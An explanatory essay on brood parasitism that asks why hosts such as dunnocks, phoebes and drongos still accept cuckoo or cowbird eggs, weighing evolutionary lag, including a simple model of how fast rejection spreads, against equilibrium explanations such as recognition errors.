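# Why evolved perceptual defences stay incomplete after long arms races

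## Hosts that still accept parasites, and why this needs explaining

The common cuckoo (*Cuculus canorus*) does not raise its own young. The female lays each egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler or a meadow pipit. Davies (1999) describes the routine in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*. She visits in the late afternoon, during the days when the host is laying its own clutch, and takes under ten seconds to remove one egg and lay hers in its place. She does this about eight times in a season. Her egg needs a day's less incubation than the host's eggs, so it hatches first. A few hours later the cuckoo chick, still naked and blind, pushes all the other eggs and hatchlings out of the nest. The foster parents feed it for about 20 days in the nest and for another two weeks after it leaves, even when it weighs about six times as much as they do.

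In brood parasitism, an animal (the parasite) leaves its young for another species (the host) to raise. Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore (2014), in *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites*, estimate that about 1% of bird species breed this way. They count seven separate origins: three among the cuckoos, and one each among the cowbirds of the Americas, the Old World finches, the honeyguides and the ducks. Some fish and insects are also brood parasites. The common cuckoo is an evicting parasite, meaning that its chick removes or kills all of the host's own young. Cowbirds are usually less destructive. Their chicks grow up among the host's and compete with them for food, so the host may still raise some of its own.

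Oddly, the host keeps feeding the remaining chick even though the evidence is in front of it. Its own brood has gone, and the chick is enormous. Something similar happens outside nests when some snakes catch fish by triggering the fish's own escape reflex. Such cases also bear on whether an artificial perceptual system can ever be fully robust, meaning correct on every input that an adversary might choose within some stated range.

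### Acceptance, rejection and the arms race

A host that keeps a foreign egg or chick is an acceptor, and one that gets rid of it is a rejecter. *Nest desertion as an anti-parasitism strategy in hosts* (2023) lists throwing out the egg or nestling, burying the egg, and abandoning the nest as ways to reject. All of these depend on the bird noticing that something is wrong, so they are perceptual defences, which use the senses to detect and resist a deceiver. Attacking an adult cuckoo near the nest is also a perceptual defence.

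We expect hosts to have such defences because rejecting a parasite's egg can increase their fitness, meaning their success in leaving descendants. A pair of reed warblers that accepts a cuckoo egg gets no young of its own from that nest and spends about five weeks feeding the chick that destroyed its brood. A pair that throws the egg out in time can still raise the rest of the clutch. If the difference between the two pairs is partly inherited, rejecters will become more common over the generations. The strength of this effect is the selection pressure on hosts to reject.

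Once many hosts throw out odd-looking eggs, the cuckoos that leave the most young are those whose eggs happen to look like the host's, and over time the eggs come to match. This is mimicry, a resemblance that evolved because it deceives the receiver. Good mimicry favours hosts that can detect smaller differences, which in turn favours cuckoos whose eggs match more closely. Biologists call this cycle an evolutionary arms race.

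The cuckoo's laying routine looks very much like a product of an arms race. Davies and Michael Brooke put model cuckoo eggs into reed warbler nests under different conditions. Davies reports that the warblers rejected eggs unlike their own more often than good copies, but rejected even good copies every time if the egg appeared before they had started their clutch. They also rejected more eggs at dawn, when warblers lay, than in the afternoon, when they are more often away, and more after seeing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. A real cuckoo avoids all of these triggers if it lays a matching egg in the afternoon, after the host has begun laying, and leaves within ten seconds.

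### How many hosts reject an egg unlike their own

Most of what biologists know about rejection comes from fake eggs. In a typical experiment, reported in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, Thorogood and Davies (2013) made resin eggs of the same size and mass as a real cuckoo egg, painted them with acrylics, and put one in each reed warbler nest, mostly on the day the fourth egg appeared. Two of the three designs, a pale grey egg with brown speckles and a plain pale blue one, copied cuckoo eggs meant for other hosts and did not look like reed warbler eggs. The third, pale green with heavy green spots, resembled a reed warbler's egg. Birds cannot puncture resin, and the paint may lack some of the colours that birds see, so the absolute rejection rates deserve some caution. But hosts' responses to the badly matched fakes predict how well real cuckoo eggs match the eggs of each host,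 which is good reason to think that the fakes measure something real.

A badly matched, or non-mimetic, egg is an easy test for a host, which fails if it keeps an egg that a person could pick out at a glance. Davies pooled results from such tests for 109 host species: 24 hosts of the common cuckoo in Europe, 34 hosts of various cuckoos in southern Africa, and 51 hosts of cowbirds, split about evenly between North and South America. He classed each species by the share of its nests from which the model egg was missing afterwards. The rejecter counts below are each total minus the other two groups.

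| Response to a non-mimetic egg | Cowbird hosts (51 species) | Cuckoo hosts (58 species) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptors (rejection at under 25% of nests) | 27 (53%) | 15 (26%) |
| Intermediate (26–75%) | 5 (10%) | 17 (29%) |
| Rejecters (over 75%) | 19 (37%) | 26 (45%) |

About half of the cowbird hosts and a quarter of the cuckoo hosts mostly keep an egg that looks nothing like theirs. Of the 51 cowbird hosts, 46 either mostly accept or mostly reject such eggs, while a good many cuckoo hosts fall in between. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in the share of acceptors less than 1% of the time, and in the share of intermediate species less than 5% of the time. Davies found no difference between European and African hosts, or between North and South American ones. This suggests that the difference depends on the kind of parasite, but the survey cannot settle the question because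 all its cowbird hosts are American and all its cuckoo hosts are from the Old World.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. Different researchers used different model eggs against hosts with differently coloured eggs, so "non-mimetic" had no standard meaning. A species average can also hide differences between populations. Still, researchers tested sixteen species in both Britain and Norway, and the species ranked similarly by rejection rate in the two countries (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order). The differences between species seem to be real, but they are still puzzling, and *Egg-Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host* (2026) describes the variation within and among host populations as a continuing challenge to understand.

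### The dunnock and the drongo

The best-known acceptor is the dunnock, a small brown songbird and one of the cuckoo's favourite hosts in Britain. Its eggs are plain turquoise blue, while the cuckoo eggs laid among them are pale brown with dense spots. According to Davies, dunnocks show no rejection at all. The cuckoos that specialise on them have evolved no colour match, as expected if dunnocks put no pressure on them to do so. Lack of exposure cannot fully explain the dunnocks' acceptance, because they suffer about as much parasitism as hosts that do reject.

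Other hosts also accept eggs unlike their own. In Africa, the Jacobin cuckoo lays a pure white egg among the spotted eggs of bulbuls, and the red-chested cuckoo lays a plain brown one among the paler, spotted eggs of the Cape robin. In some species, a mismatched egg may survive because the host cannot see it. *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* (2022) mentions cuckoos that lay dark eggs in domed nests, where the egg blends into the dim interior. This does not explain why the dunnock accepts mismatched eggs, because it builds an open cup nest.

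Common cuckoo hosts that reject more foreign eggs tend to face cuckoo eggs that look more like their own. The cuckoo is divided into host-races, strains of females that each favour one host and lay their own type of egg. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* (2023) reports that hosts of the best-matching races reject 60–100% of foreign eggs, while hosts of the poorer matches reject 0–40%. The hosts whose cuckoo eggs should be easiest to spot therefore mostly fail to reject them. This is strange on its own but makes more sense as the outcome of an arms race, since close copies evolve only where hosts throw out poor ones.

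The fork-tailed drongo, an African songbird, may be close to the limit of how well a host can defend itself against a parasite. Its specialist parasite, the African cuckoo, lays eggs so like the drongo's that field workers sometimes missed one until it hatched. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, measured both species' eggs at a site in southern Zambia. According to their model of drongo colour vision, the average cuckoo egg and the average drongo egg look the same colour to a drongo. A statistical classifier using colour and pattern assigned only about two-thirds of the eggs to the right species, compared with the half expected from guessing.

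The drongos do much better than the classifier because a female only has to recognise her own eggs, which is easier than telling whether an egg is a cuckoo's. She lays one type of egg all her life, and the types vary greatly between females: white or reddish-brown, and plain, speckled or blotched. A cuckoo egg that could pass as a drongo egg therefore usually doesn't match the clutch it is laid in. To test this, the team swapped one egg in a clutch for another drongo's egg, chosen where possible to resemble the clutch. The birds rejected the foreign egg in 76 of 114 trials.

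Lund and colleagues then fitted a model of rejection to these trials and ran it on 1,000 random pairings of real cuckoo and drongo eggs. It predicted rejection in 93.7% of cases. When they assumed instead that every drongo and every cuckoo laid its species' average egg, the figure fell to 35.9%, so nearly all of the drongo's advantage seems to come from variation among females. The 93.7% is a prediction based on only 28 cuckoo eggs, and nobody has observed that rate in real nests. If it is roughly right, drongos still accept about one cuckoo egg in sixteen. Assuming that a female African cuckoo lays twenty eggs a year, and allowing for the many drongo nests that fail for other reasons, the team estimated that she fledges about one chick every four years. The African cuckoo remains fairly common, so the few eggs that drongos accept are apparently enough to sustain it.

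### Evidence that hosts evolved their defences against parasites

The simplest reading of the evidence is that small birds do not reject odd eggs by default, and that hosts came to do so because parasites made it worthwhile. If rejection were just a habit of clearing odd objects out of the nest, which dunnocks happen to lack, their acceptance would be less puzzling. The best evidence against that alternative comes from birds that cuckoos cannot use, either because they nest in holes that a laying cuckoo cannot enter or because they feed their young on seeds, on which a cuckoo chick does badly. Davies reports that when researchers put odd eggs into the nests of such species in Britain, Norway and Namibia, the birds rejected few or none of them. Darkness might explain this in the hole-nesters, but not in seed-eaters that nest in the open.

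Suitable hosts are also more likely to attack a stuffed cuckoo, while unsuitable species take little notice of it. Reed warblers match their aggression closely to the threat. They attack cuckoos near the nest but mob hawks only from a safe distance, and they stop attacking cuckoos once their young have fledged. A cuckoo can parasitise or rob a nest with eggs and will kill nestlings, but it is no danger to fledglings.

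Suitable and unsuitable hosts can be hard to tell apart. Yang and colleagues (2013) studied the Asian verditer flycatcher, which eats insects and seemed to be a suitable host that cuckoos had overlooked. But it fed its newly hatched chicks entirely on beetles and grasshoppers, which cuckoo chicks placed in its nests could not digest. If the flycatcher accepted foreign eggs, its poor suitability as a host would explain why.

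Some species that no cuckoo or cowbird now exploits also reject foreign eggs, and biologists have traditionally taken this as a trace of ancient parasitism. *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula* (2016) offers another possible explanation, which is that females of many birds lay in the nests of their own species, and hosts could have evolved rejection in response. Rejection in any single species is therefore weak evidence of a past conflict with cuckoos. Parasitism within a species is a much harder way to explain the attacks on adult cuckoos or the general lack of rejection among the unsuitable species.

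If defences do evolve where parasites make them beneficial, the dunnock's acceptance of cuckoo eggs is harder to explain. Hosts have also had a long time to evolve defences. Feeney and colleagues date five of the seven origins of brood parasitism in birds to more than five million years ago; the other two, in cowbirds and the parasitic duck, are more recent. A parasite's relationship with a particular host can be much younger than the parasite itself. It is estimated at about three million years for some races of the greater honeyguide and 65,000–80,000 years for some races of the common cuckoo. For small birds that can breed at a year old, even the shorter span is tens of thousands of generations.

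### The proposed explanations

There are several explanations, and more than one could be true of the same host. Evolutionary lag is the idea that a better defence would benefit the host but has not yet evolved or spread. Evolutionary equilibrium is the idea that accepting some deception is the best outcome available to the host, because defence has drawbacks, such as throwing out one's own egg by mistake. Parasites also change in response to hosts, so a defence that worked well against one kind of egg may work badly against the next. Another explanation is that a bird that learns what its young look like from its first nest may learn the wrong thing, which could be why hosts that are good at recognising foreign eggs still accept a cuckoo chick. The rare-enemy effect is weak selection on victims to resist an enemy that few of them ever meet. According to the life-dinner principle, the side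 with more to lose in each encounter is under stronger selection to win it.

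## Evolutionary lag: a defence that would pay but has not yet spread

If evolutionary lag explains the dunnock's acceptance, dunnocks would do better to throw out cuckoo eggs but haven't had enough time to evolve the habit. Davies suggests two ways this could happen. The population may lack any genetic variant that makes a bird reject eggs, so selection cannot favour rejection. Or the variant may be present but spread slowly, because cuckoos visit few nests and the ability to reject their eggs is seldom useful. A missing variant could leave a species without a defence for almost any length of time, but slow spread can last only for a limited period, which a simple calculation can roughly estimate.

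### Why the variant might be missing

Rothstein (1975) makes the case for a missing variant in *An Experimental and Teleonomic Investigation of Avian Brood Parasitism*. Between 1966 and 1971, he put cowbird eggs, nearly all of them painted plaster copies, into 640 nests of 43 North American species. He usually removed one of the host's eggs at the same time, as a cowbird does. He counted a cowbird egg as accepted if it was still undamaged in an active nest five days later.

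Seven species rejected about 88% or more of the eggs, and the other 23 rejected 42% or less. Gray catbirds rejected 50 of 53, while red-winged blackbirds kept 89 of 92 and eastern phoebes kept 47 of 50. Accepting the eggs is especially harmful to the phoebe. Its own eggs take 15 or 16 days to hatch, which gives a cowbird chick a long head start, and once the cowbird has hatched there is virtually no chance that any young phoebe will leave the nest alive.

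Rothstein looked for something that set the accepters apart. They stood to lose at least as much as the rejecters. He thought only six of the 23 accepters had eggs that could be confused with a cowbird's. Weakness or a small bill did not seem to be the problem either, because four of the accepting species kept nearly all the miniature cowbird eggs he gave them. The phoebes kept all 11 of theirs, although a phoebe in another trial had removed an egg much larger than a cowbird's.

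He did notice that rejecters tend to have large bills and nests that are easy to find. Cowbirds probably find such nests more often, which would strengthen selection for rejection. Bill size could matter when the behaviour first appears. If a bird inherited a slight tendency to tug at odd eggs, a large bill might let it remove one with little effort, and the bird would benefit. The same effort would fail with a small bill, so selection would not favour the tendency.

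But phoebes and red-winged blackbirds have large bills and conspicuous nests, often suffer heavy parasitism, and still accept the parasite's eggs. Rothstein suggested that, by chance, the genetic change that starts a species towards rejection may have appeared in the rejecters but not yet in these accepters. He added that such a change could be very rare if ejection needs several new genes at once. Selection could not then favour any of the genes until one bird had them all, because a bird either gets the egg out or doesn't. He had doubts about this himself, since the same family can contain both kinds of species, such as the American robin, which rejects, and the wood thrush, which accepts.

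Population size should matter a great deal, because more births mean more chances for a rare change to arise. Rothstein's example is Kirtland's warbler, which cowbirds harm badly and which numbered only about 400 birds in the early 1970s. Suppose, for illustration, that one bird in a million is born with a variant that makes it reject cowbird eggs. A population that replaces 400 birds each generation would wait 2,500 generations on average for the first such bird, while a population that replaces ten million would produce about ten every generation. The variant has therefore plausibly never arisen in Kirtland's warbler, but for it to be missing in an abundant bird like the red-winged blackbird, the change would have to be far rarer than one in a million.

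The larger weakness of the argument is that Rothstein reached it by elimination, without genetic evidence. Chance could be the right explanation for the phoebe, but it doesn't predict which species should be accepters, so it would fit almost any other list of them equally well.

### How long a useful defence takes to spread

Suppose a host lays four eggs, and a single gene determines whether it accepts or rejects a cuckoo's egg. Real birds carry two copies of most genes, but a model with one copy, called a haploid model, keeps the arithmetic simple. A cuckoo removes one host egg when it lays. Davies reports that a reed warbler cracks half an egg of its own on average while throwing out the cuckoo's, which leaves it with 2.5. An acceptor raises none of its own young from a parasitised nest. The model also assumes that rejecters always pick the right egg and lose nothing when there is no cuckoo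 egg. These assumptions favour rejection, so the model should overestimate how fast it spreads.

If cuckoos lay in a share *p* of nests, an acceptor averages 4(1 − *p*) eggs and a rejecter averages 4(1 − *p*) + 2.5*p*. Dividing the rejecter's average by the acceptor's gives

*w* = 1 + 2.5*p* / (4(1 − *p*)).

The ratio of rejecters to acceptors grows by this factor every generation. Davies gives 6% as the average rate of parasitism on reed warblers across Britain. At that rate *w* is about 1.04, so a rejecter has an advantage of about 4%. If one bird in 10,000 is a rejecter at the start, the ratio has to rise from 1:9,999 to 1:1 before rejecters make up half the population. This takes ln(9,999) / ln(*w*) generations, or about 235. At 50% parasitism the advantage is over 60%, and the same change takes about 19 generations.

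A new variant starts in a single bird, however, and that bird may die young or raise no chicks for reasons unrelated to cuckoos. Most new variants disappear this way, even useful ones. The last column of the table gives the chance that a single copy avoids being lost this way, assuming a large population in which the number of surviving offspring varies randomly around its average (a Poisson distribution).

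| Share of nests parasitised | Rejecter's advantage | Generations from 1 in 10,000 to half | Generations from 25% to 75% | Chance that a single new copy survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | about 1,460 | about 350 | 1% |
| 6% | 4% | about 235 | about 56 | 8% |
| 20% | 16% | about 63 | about 15 | 26% |
| 50% | 63% | about 19 | about 5 | 66% |

At 6% parasitism, more than nine in ten new rejecting variants disappear. A rare mutation might have to occur about a dozen times before it spreads, so the wait is longer than the mutation rate alone would suggest.

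Once a defensive variant has taken hold, it spreads quickly compared with the age of many of these relationships. Some races of the common cuckoo have used their hosts for tens of thousands of generations, and in the model it spreads in fewer than 1,500, even at 1% parasitism. Slow spread is therefore a poor explanation for why an old host still accepts the parasite, unless something makes the spread much slower.

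The way birds inherit rejection could slow its spread. If a bird rejects only when both of its copies of the gene are the rejecting variant, that variant almost never has any effect while it is rare. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000, only one bird in 100 million would have two copies. With the same 4% advantage, selection alone would then need roughly 250,000 generations to bring the variant to half of all copies. In a real population, chance would remove the variant or carry it to a higher frequency long before that. The estimate of 235 generations therefore depends heavily on the assumption that one copy is enough to cause rejection.

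Geography can also slow the spread. Peer, Rivers and colleagues (2017), in *The Brown-Headed Cowbird*, describe small woods in the American Midwest where cowbirds parasitise many nests and predators destroy many others. These woods produce few young, and birds keep moving in from large forests with hardly any cowbirds. Most of a host's descendants may therefore come from places where rejection brings no benefit. In the model, if cowbirds parasitised half the nests in such woods but only 5% of the population nested there, the average parasitism rate would be 2.5%, and rejecters would need about 580 generations to reach half the population instead of 19. Peer and colleagues present this as an alternative to lag, though it could equally be a cause of lag.

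Davies uses the speed of spread to explain why most cowbird host species either accept or reject parasitic eggs, while many cuckoo hosts have intermediate rejection rates. Cowbirds tend to parasitise a larger share of nests, so rejection should spread quickly through a host species, and surveys would seldom find it partly spread. In the model, rejection also spreads faster when parasitism is more common, taking about 56 generations to rise from 25% to 75% at 6% parasitism and about five at 50%.

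But 56 generations is still a very short time. If each cuckoo host passes through intermediate rejection rates only once in thousands of generations, a survey should find hardly any species with those rates, but Davies found 17 out of 58. Either many of these species met cuckoos recently, or their intermediate rates are not a stage on the way to full rejection. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos*, mention a case that supports the second explanation. Over 70 years, neither the rate of cuckoo parasitism on great reed warblers nor the warblers' rejection of cuckoo eggs changed much. If rejection had simply been spreading through the species, it should have risen noticeably in that time.

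Davies proposed a more direct test using the cuckoos. If lag explains why hosts accept cuckoo eggs, the youngest cuckoo races should have the least discriminating hosts and the worst-matching eggs. Genetic differences between the races should show which are youngest, but when Davies wrote in 1999, geneticists had looked for such differences and found none.

### Old and new hosts of the cowbird

If lag explains weak defences, hosts with a long history of parasitism should be better defended than hosts that met the parasite recently. The brown-headed cowbird, a North American brood parasite, lives in short grassland, which was extensive only on the Great Plains until European settlers cleared the eastern forests. It probably reached New York State no more than two or three centuries ago. In 1965 the ornithologist Harold Mayfield proposed that grassland birds, which had been hosts for longer,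 should have stronger defences than forest birds.

Rothstein's egg experiments gave only weak support to evolutionary lag. All his rejecters breed on at least part of the Great Plains, but so do 20 of the 23 accepters. Two of the accepters, the eastern meadowlark and the vesper sparrow, nest in treeless grassland and should have been exposed to cowbirds for as long as any species has. He also pointed out that the Plains once had more trees than people tend to assume, so some birds now considered forest species may be old hosts too.

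A later comparison supported lag more clearly. In *Nest desertion and cowbird parasitism*, Hosoi and Rothstein (2000) compiled published rates at which hosts desert parasitised nests, for 60 populations of 35 species. They sorted the species into forest, intermediate and nonforest birds. Cowbirds rarely go deep into forest, so forest species had little contact with them until people broke the forests up. Nonforest species deserted parasitised nests significantly more often than forest species did. Hosoi and Rothstein found that the difference could not be explained by predation, the rate of parasitism, the length of the laying season or kinship between the species.

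Their most useful result is that, among nonforest species, those that lose more of their own young to a cowbird desert more often, while forest species show no such relationship. We would expect this if selection has had time to adjust the behaviour of the old, nonforest hosts to the harm parasitism does them, but has not yet done so in the new, forest hosts. A general difference between forest and open country would not easily explain the pattern. For example, if forest birds deserted less just because good nest sites are scarcer there, those that lose the most young should still desert more than the others.

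Deserting a nest and throwing out an egg are different defences, however. Hosoi and Rothstein found that few hosts, if any, desert because of the cowbird egg itself, even though nearly all of them lay eggs that look different from it. They think the birds desert in response to seeing an adult cowbird. Egg recognition seems harder to evolve than a greater readiness to desert, and a species that does evolve it soon starts throwing eggs out. The comparison is therefore good evidence that defences take time to evolve, but it doesn't show how long egg recognition takes.

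Prothonotary warblers, which nest in holes and have probably met cowbirds only recently, show how limited a new host's defences may be. *Experiments and observations of prothonotary warblers* reports that they deserted only about 6% of 560 nests in which a cowbird laid during the warbler's own laying period, but 56% of 151 nests in which it laid before the warbler's first egg. The warblers deserted just as readily when researchers put a warbler egg or a die into the empty nest. They seem to respond to finding anything in a nest before they have laid, not to cowbird eggs in particular, and this response no longer helps them once they have started laying.

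In his thesis, *An experimental investigation of egg rejection behavior in the grackles, Quiscalus*, Brian Peer reviewed the traits shared by cowbird hosts that reject eggs. Rejection was associated with historic contact with cowbirds, body size, bill size and taxonomic group. Peer and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2004 paper by Peer and Sealy, describe the typical rejecter as a large bird of open country or forest edges, with a bill over 17 mm long and eggs unlike a cowbird's. They still consider evolutionary lag the best explanation for why cowbird hosts in general accept cowbird eggs.

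Of these correlates, only historic contact follows directly from lag. The link with bill size fits Rothstein's idea about how ejection gets started, but we would also expect it if birds with large bills can eject eggs more easily. Peer thought that hosts with cowbird-like eggs might have reached an equilibrium, because they risk throwing out their own eggs by mistake.

The red-winged blackbird is the clearest case against the lag explanation. Cowbirds have parasitised it for a very long time, yet it still accepts almost every cowbird egg. It loses less to parasitism than most hosts because its eggs hatch as early as the cowbird's and its chicks can compete with the cowbird chick. These smaller losses would weaken selection for rejection and slow its spread, but in a common bird with such a long history of parasitism, lack of time alone seems unlikely to explain why rejection is still so rare.

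### Hosts that parasites have only recently found

The most direct evidence for lag would come from watching a defence spread after a parasite arrives. Biologists have reported this in three hosts. In Spain, magpies increased their rejection of badly matched eggs by 28% in nine years, according to Davies, while great spotted cuckoos went from parasitising 40% of nests to 60%. Zhang and colleagues report that Spanish magpies' rejection of great spotted cuckoo eggs rose from 0% to 10% in ten years. The two findings on rejection may well be compatible, because great spotted cuckoo eggs resemble magpie eggs, and a bird can get better at spotting badly matched eggs well before it can spot closely matched ones.

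In Japan, common cuckoos began to lay in the nests of azure-winged magpies about 40 years ago. The magpies rarely defended themselves at first, but their attacks on cuckoos and their rejection of eggs both rose sharply within a few decades (Jiang, Liang and Zhang, 2025, *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection*).

The third case is the village weaver, an African bird that people brought to the Caribbean island of Hispaniola as early as the eighteenth century. In Africa, diederik cuckoos parasitise it. On Hispaniola it had no brood parasites until shiny cowbirds arrived in the early 1970s. In *The decline of an adaptation in the absence of a presumed selection pressure*, Cruz and Wiley (1989) found that the island's weavers accepted dummy eggs and unfamiliar weaver eggs, and suggested that rejection had declined while there were no parasites. Ten years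 later, *Rapid increase of host defence against brood parasites in a recently parasitized area* (Robert and Sorci, 1999) reported that the weavers' defence had increased.

All three rises could be flexible responses, in which birds change their behaviour without any change in their genes. If individual magpies reject more eggs when they see more cuckoos, rejection will rise with parasitism even in a population that is not evolving. Hosts are known to respond flexibly, and Thorogood and Davies argue that this is why reed warblers' rejection fell from 61% to 11% as cuckoos grew scarce.

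The speed of the change in the Spanish magpies does not by itself show whether it was genetic or a flexible response by individual birds. In the model above, three generations at 50% parasitism would raise rejecters from 50% of the population to 81%. If a magpie generation is about three years, selection could therefore produce a rise of 28 percentage points in nine years, provided that rejecters were already common when it began. Magpies sometimes raise a few of their own young beside a great spotted cuckoo, so the real advantage of rejection would be smaller and the rise slower. *An experimental test of host's life history traits modulation* (2017) provides some evidence against a flexible response: magpies did not reject more eggs when researchers made the risk of parasitism by great spotted cuckoos seem higher. One experiment within a season cannot rule out slower learning over a lifetime,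 but genetic change remains a serious possibility.

The Japanese case looks weaker as an example of new evolution. Jiang and colleagues report that other researchers considered the rise too fast for genetic change, and proposed that the magpies already had the ability to reject and began to use it. Studies in China support the idea that the ability is old. Jiang's team put quail eggs into 31 azure-winged magpie nests in north-eastern China, in a population where they had seen no parasitism for at least three years, and the birds rejected 28 of them. *Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure-Winged Magpies* reports very high rejection of badly matched eggs in all three Chinese populations tested.

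Oddly, the Chinese birds don't show the flexibility that the Japanese explanation requires. Jiang and colleagues ran half of their trials before cuckoos returned in spring and half afterwards. The magpies rejected 13 of 16 eggs before and 15 of 15 after, but the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps birds that already reject nearly every egg can't increase their rejection rate much. Japanese magpies may also have partly lost the ability to reject eggs, with selection then restoring it from variants still present at low frequency. This would be much faster than evolving it through a new mutation, and would look very similar to learning.

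On Hispaniola, the main uncertainty is whether egg rejection ever disappeared. Cruz, Prather and colleagues (2008), in *Egg rejection behavior in a population exposed to parasitism*, tested weavers over a wide area of the island from 1999 to 2002. The birds rejected eggs more often when the eggs differed more from their own. They also note that several studies since 1989 have found that accepting dissimilar eggs is not typical of the species across the island. If the weavers of 1989 were an unusual sample, the rapid increase in rejection may partly reflect where researchers tested the birds.

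In Africa, a female weaver's eggs match one another but differ from other females' eggs, as a drongo's do. On Hispaniola, the eggs within a clutch have become more varied and the eggs of different females more alike. A weaver there could be as willing to reject eggs as an African one and still accept more foreign eggs, because fewer of them look foreign. The rejection rate therefore depends on both the bird's readiness to reject and how easily it can recognise a foreign egg, which can evolve separately.

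None of these three populations is clear evidence of a new defence arising and spreading, because in each of them at least some of the birds may have had the ability before the parasite arrived. This may be why they responded so quickly, and why the phoebe, whose ancestors may never have had it, has not responded.

### Defences that outlast the parasite

Evolution can also lag in the other direction, when a host keeps a defence it no longer needs. Zhang and colleagues studied three species of bunting, small ground-nesting birds, in south-western China. Over several years they found one parasitised nest out of 115 in the yellow-throated bunting, one out of 222 in the south rock bunting and one out of 25 in the crested bunting. They then put a blue clay egg, quite unlike the buntings' spotted ones, into other nests. Yellow-throated buntings rejected 25 of 28, south rock buntings 32 of 36 and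 crested buntings all 16. Yellow-throated and south rock buntings also rejected about 80% of red eggs, which some other hosts accept more readily.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that cuckoos once parasitised these buntings heavily, and that the birds won the arms race and kept their defence afterwards. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence of the earlier parasitism. They also consider whether the buntings were cleaning their nests, since ground-nesting birds lose many broods to predators and a conspicuous object might attract one. But birds mostly remove objects that are not egg-shaped, so nest cleaning seems less likely to explain why they removed a whole egg.

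Introduced birds give firmer evidence, because we know roughly when they left their parasites behind. People brought the red-billed leiothrix, a cuckoo host in Asia, to Hawaii about 150 years ago. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes in a cuckoo host*, found that the Hawaiian birds still reject foreign eggs strongly, although the variation in the colour of their own eggs has changed. As with the weavers, egg appearance changed sooner than behaviour.

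Some species seem to have kept rejection for far longer. Peer tested boat-tailed grackles where no cowbirds parasitise them, and they rejected every model egg. Their close relative, the great-tailed grackle, does the same. Peer thinks their common ancestor evolved rejection in response to the giant cowbird, and that the boat-tailed grackle has kept it since the two species separated at least 10,000 years ago. *Experiments on egg discrimination in two North American corvids* (2004) similarly concludes that the black-billed magpie appears to have kept rejection since it split from the Eurasian magpie. Peer and colleagues estimate that species can keep rejection for up to several million years.

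The evidence from both birds is against the idea that eggs laid by other females of the same species keep the defence useful. The black-billed magpies ejected only 11% of other magpies' eggs, and between 22% and 49% of nests would have to receive such eggs before selection favoured ejecting them. Peer found no sign of parasitism within the species in 797 great-tailed grackle nests.

These cases affect how we should interpret the defences of living hosts. Davies reports that among hosts of the common cuckoo, the rate of rejection is unrelated to the current rate of parasitism, and he takes this as support for lag. The finding does suggest that many hosts' defences do not match their present circumstances, but this could be because a species has not yet gained a defence or because it has not yet lost one. When a parasite switches to a new host, that host may also already have a defence left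 over from an earlier parasite.

A defence can last this long only if it reduces fitness very little when there is nothing to reject. If a boat-tailed grackle generation is two years, 10,000 years is 5,000 generations. If rejecters have fallen from 99% of the population to no less than 90% in that time, their fitness disadvantage must have been less than about 1 in 2,000 per generation.

The common grackle is an exception in this group because it has lost most of its rejection behaviour. In Rothstein's experiments it kept 62 of 70 cowbird eggs. It also lays the most variable eggs of the grackles that Peer studied, and a bird whose own eggs differ from one another is more likely to mistake one of them for a foreign egg and throw it out. Peer suggests that where there are no parasites, rejection has no benefit to offset these mistakes, so selection would gradually remove it.

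## Evolutionary equilibrium: when accepting costs less than rejecting

The common grackle may have lost its defence because rejecting eggs can also harm the host, and the same idea could explain why other hosts never evolved one. If parasites visit few nests, a host may lose more by throwing out its own eggs by mistake than it gains by removing an occasional cuckoo egg. The critical parasitism rate is the share of nests parasitised at which this loss equals the gain. Rejecters leave more descendants than acceptors only above this rate. Below it, acceptance would be an evolutionary equilibrium, however long the species has lived alongside its parasite.

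This is easier to check than the idea of a missing genetic variant, because field workers can count parasitised nests and lost eggs.

### What it costs to reject an egg

Biologists have paid most attention to recognition errors, in which a host throws out its own egg after mistaking it for a foreign one. According to Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020), in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, most hosts seem to compare the eggs in the nest with an inborn or learned template of their own eggs. But a host's eggs vary within a clutch, and a parasite's egg that mimics them well may fit the template better than the host's own most unusual egg.

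Ruiz-Raya and Soler treat egg rejection as a problem in signal detection, the theory of how to make decisions on uncertain evidence. The host needs a threshold for how different an egg can look before it rejects it. A stricter threshold rejects more parasite eggs but also more of the host's own. If the two kinds of egg overlap in appearance, no threshold lets the host reject every parasite egg and keep all its own.

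A host that correctly identifies a foreign egg can still damage its own eggs while removing it. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* reports that in 1985–86, reed warblers at Wicken Fen, a marsh in eastern England, damaged or removed at least one of their own eggs in 8 of 17 ejections of a model egg.

Some hosts may be unable to eject a cowbird egg. Davies notes that small-billed hosts have trouble doing so because the shell is thick. A host that can't eject the egg can only keep it or desert the nest and start again. Keeping it may be better if nest sites are scarce or food is running out, provided that the host can raise some of its own young alongside the cowbird. Suppose it would raise one chick of its own in the parasitised nest but only 0.8 on average in a late replacement. It should stay, even though it would have raised three without the cowbird.

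This cannot be the whole explanation for cowbird hosts, because four of the accepting species in Rothstein's experiments also kept nearly all the miniature eggs he gave them. It works even less well for hosts of an evicting cuckoo. If they accept the egg, they raise none of their own young from that nest, so deserting is better if a second attempt has any reasonable chance of success. Davies reports that, among hosts of the common cuckoo, the rejection rate is unrelated to how well the birds can eject eggs.

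Rejection may harm the host in other ways, such as by provoking punishment from the parasite, but biologists have worked out the harm from recognition errors in the most detail.

### The reed warbler calculation

In 1996, Davies, Brooke and Alex Kacelnik estimated how many eggs an acceptor and a rejecter can expect to keep when the cuckoo's egg resembles the host's. A pair of reed warblers starts with four eggs. An acceptor keeps all four if no cuckoo lays in the nest and loses them all if one does.

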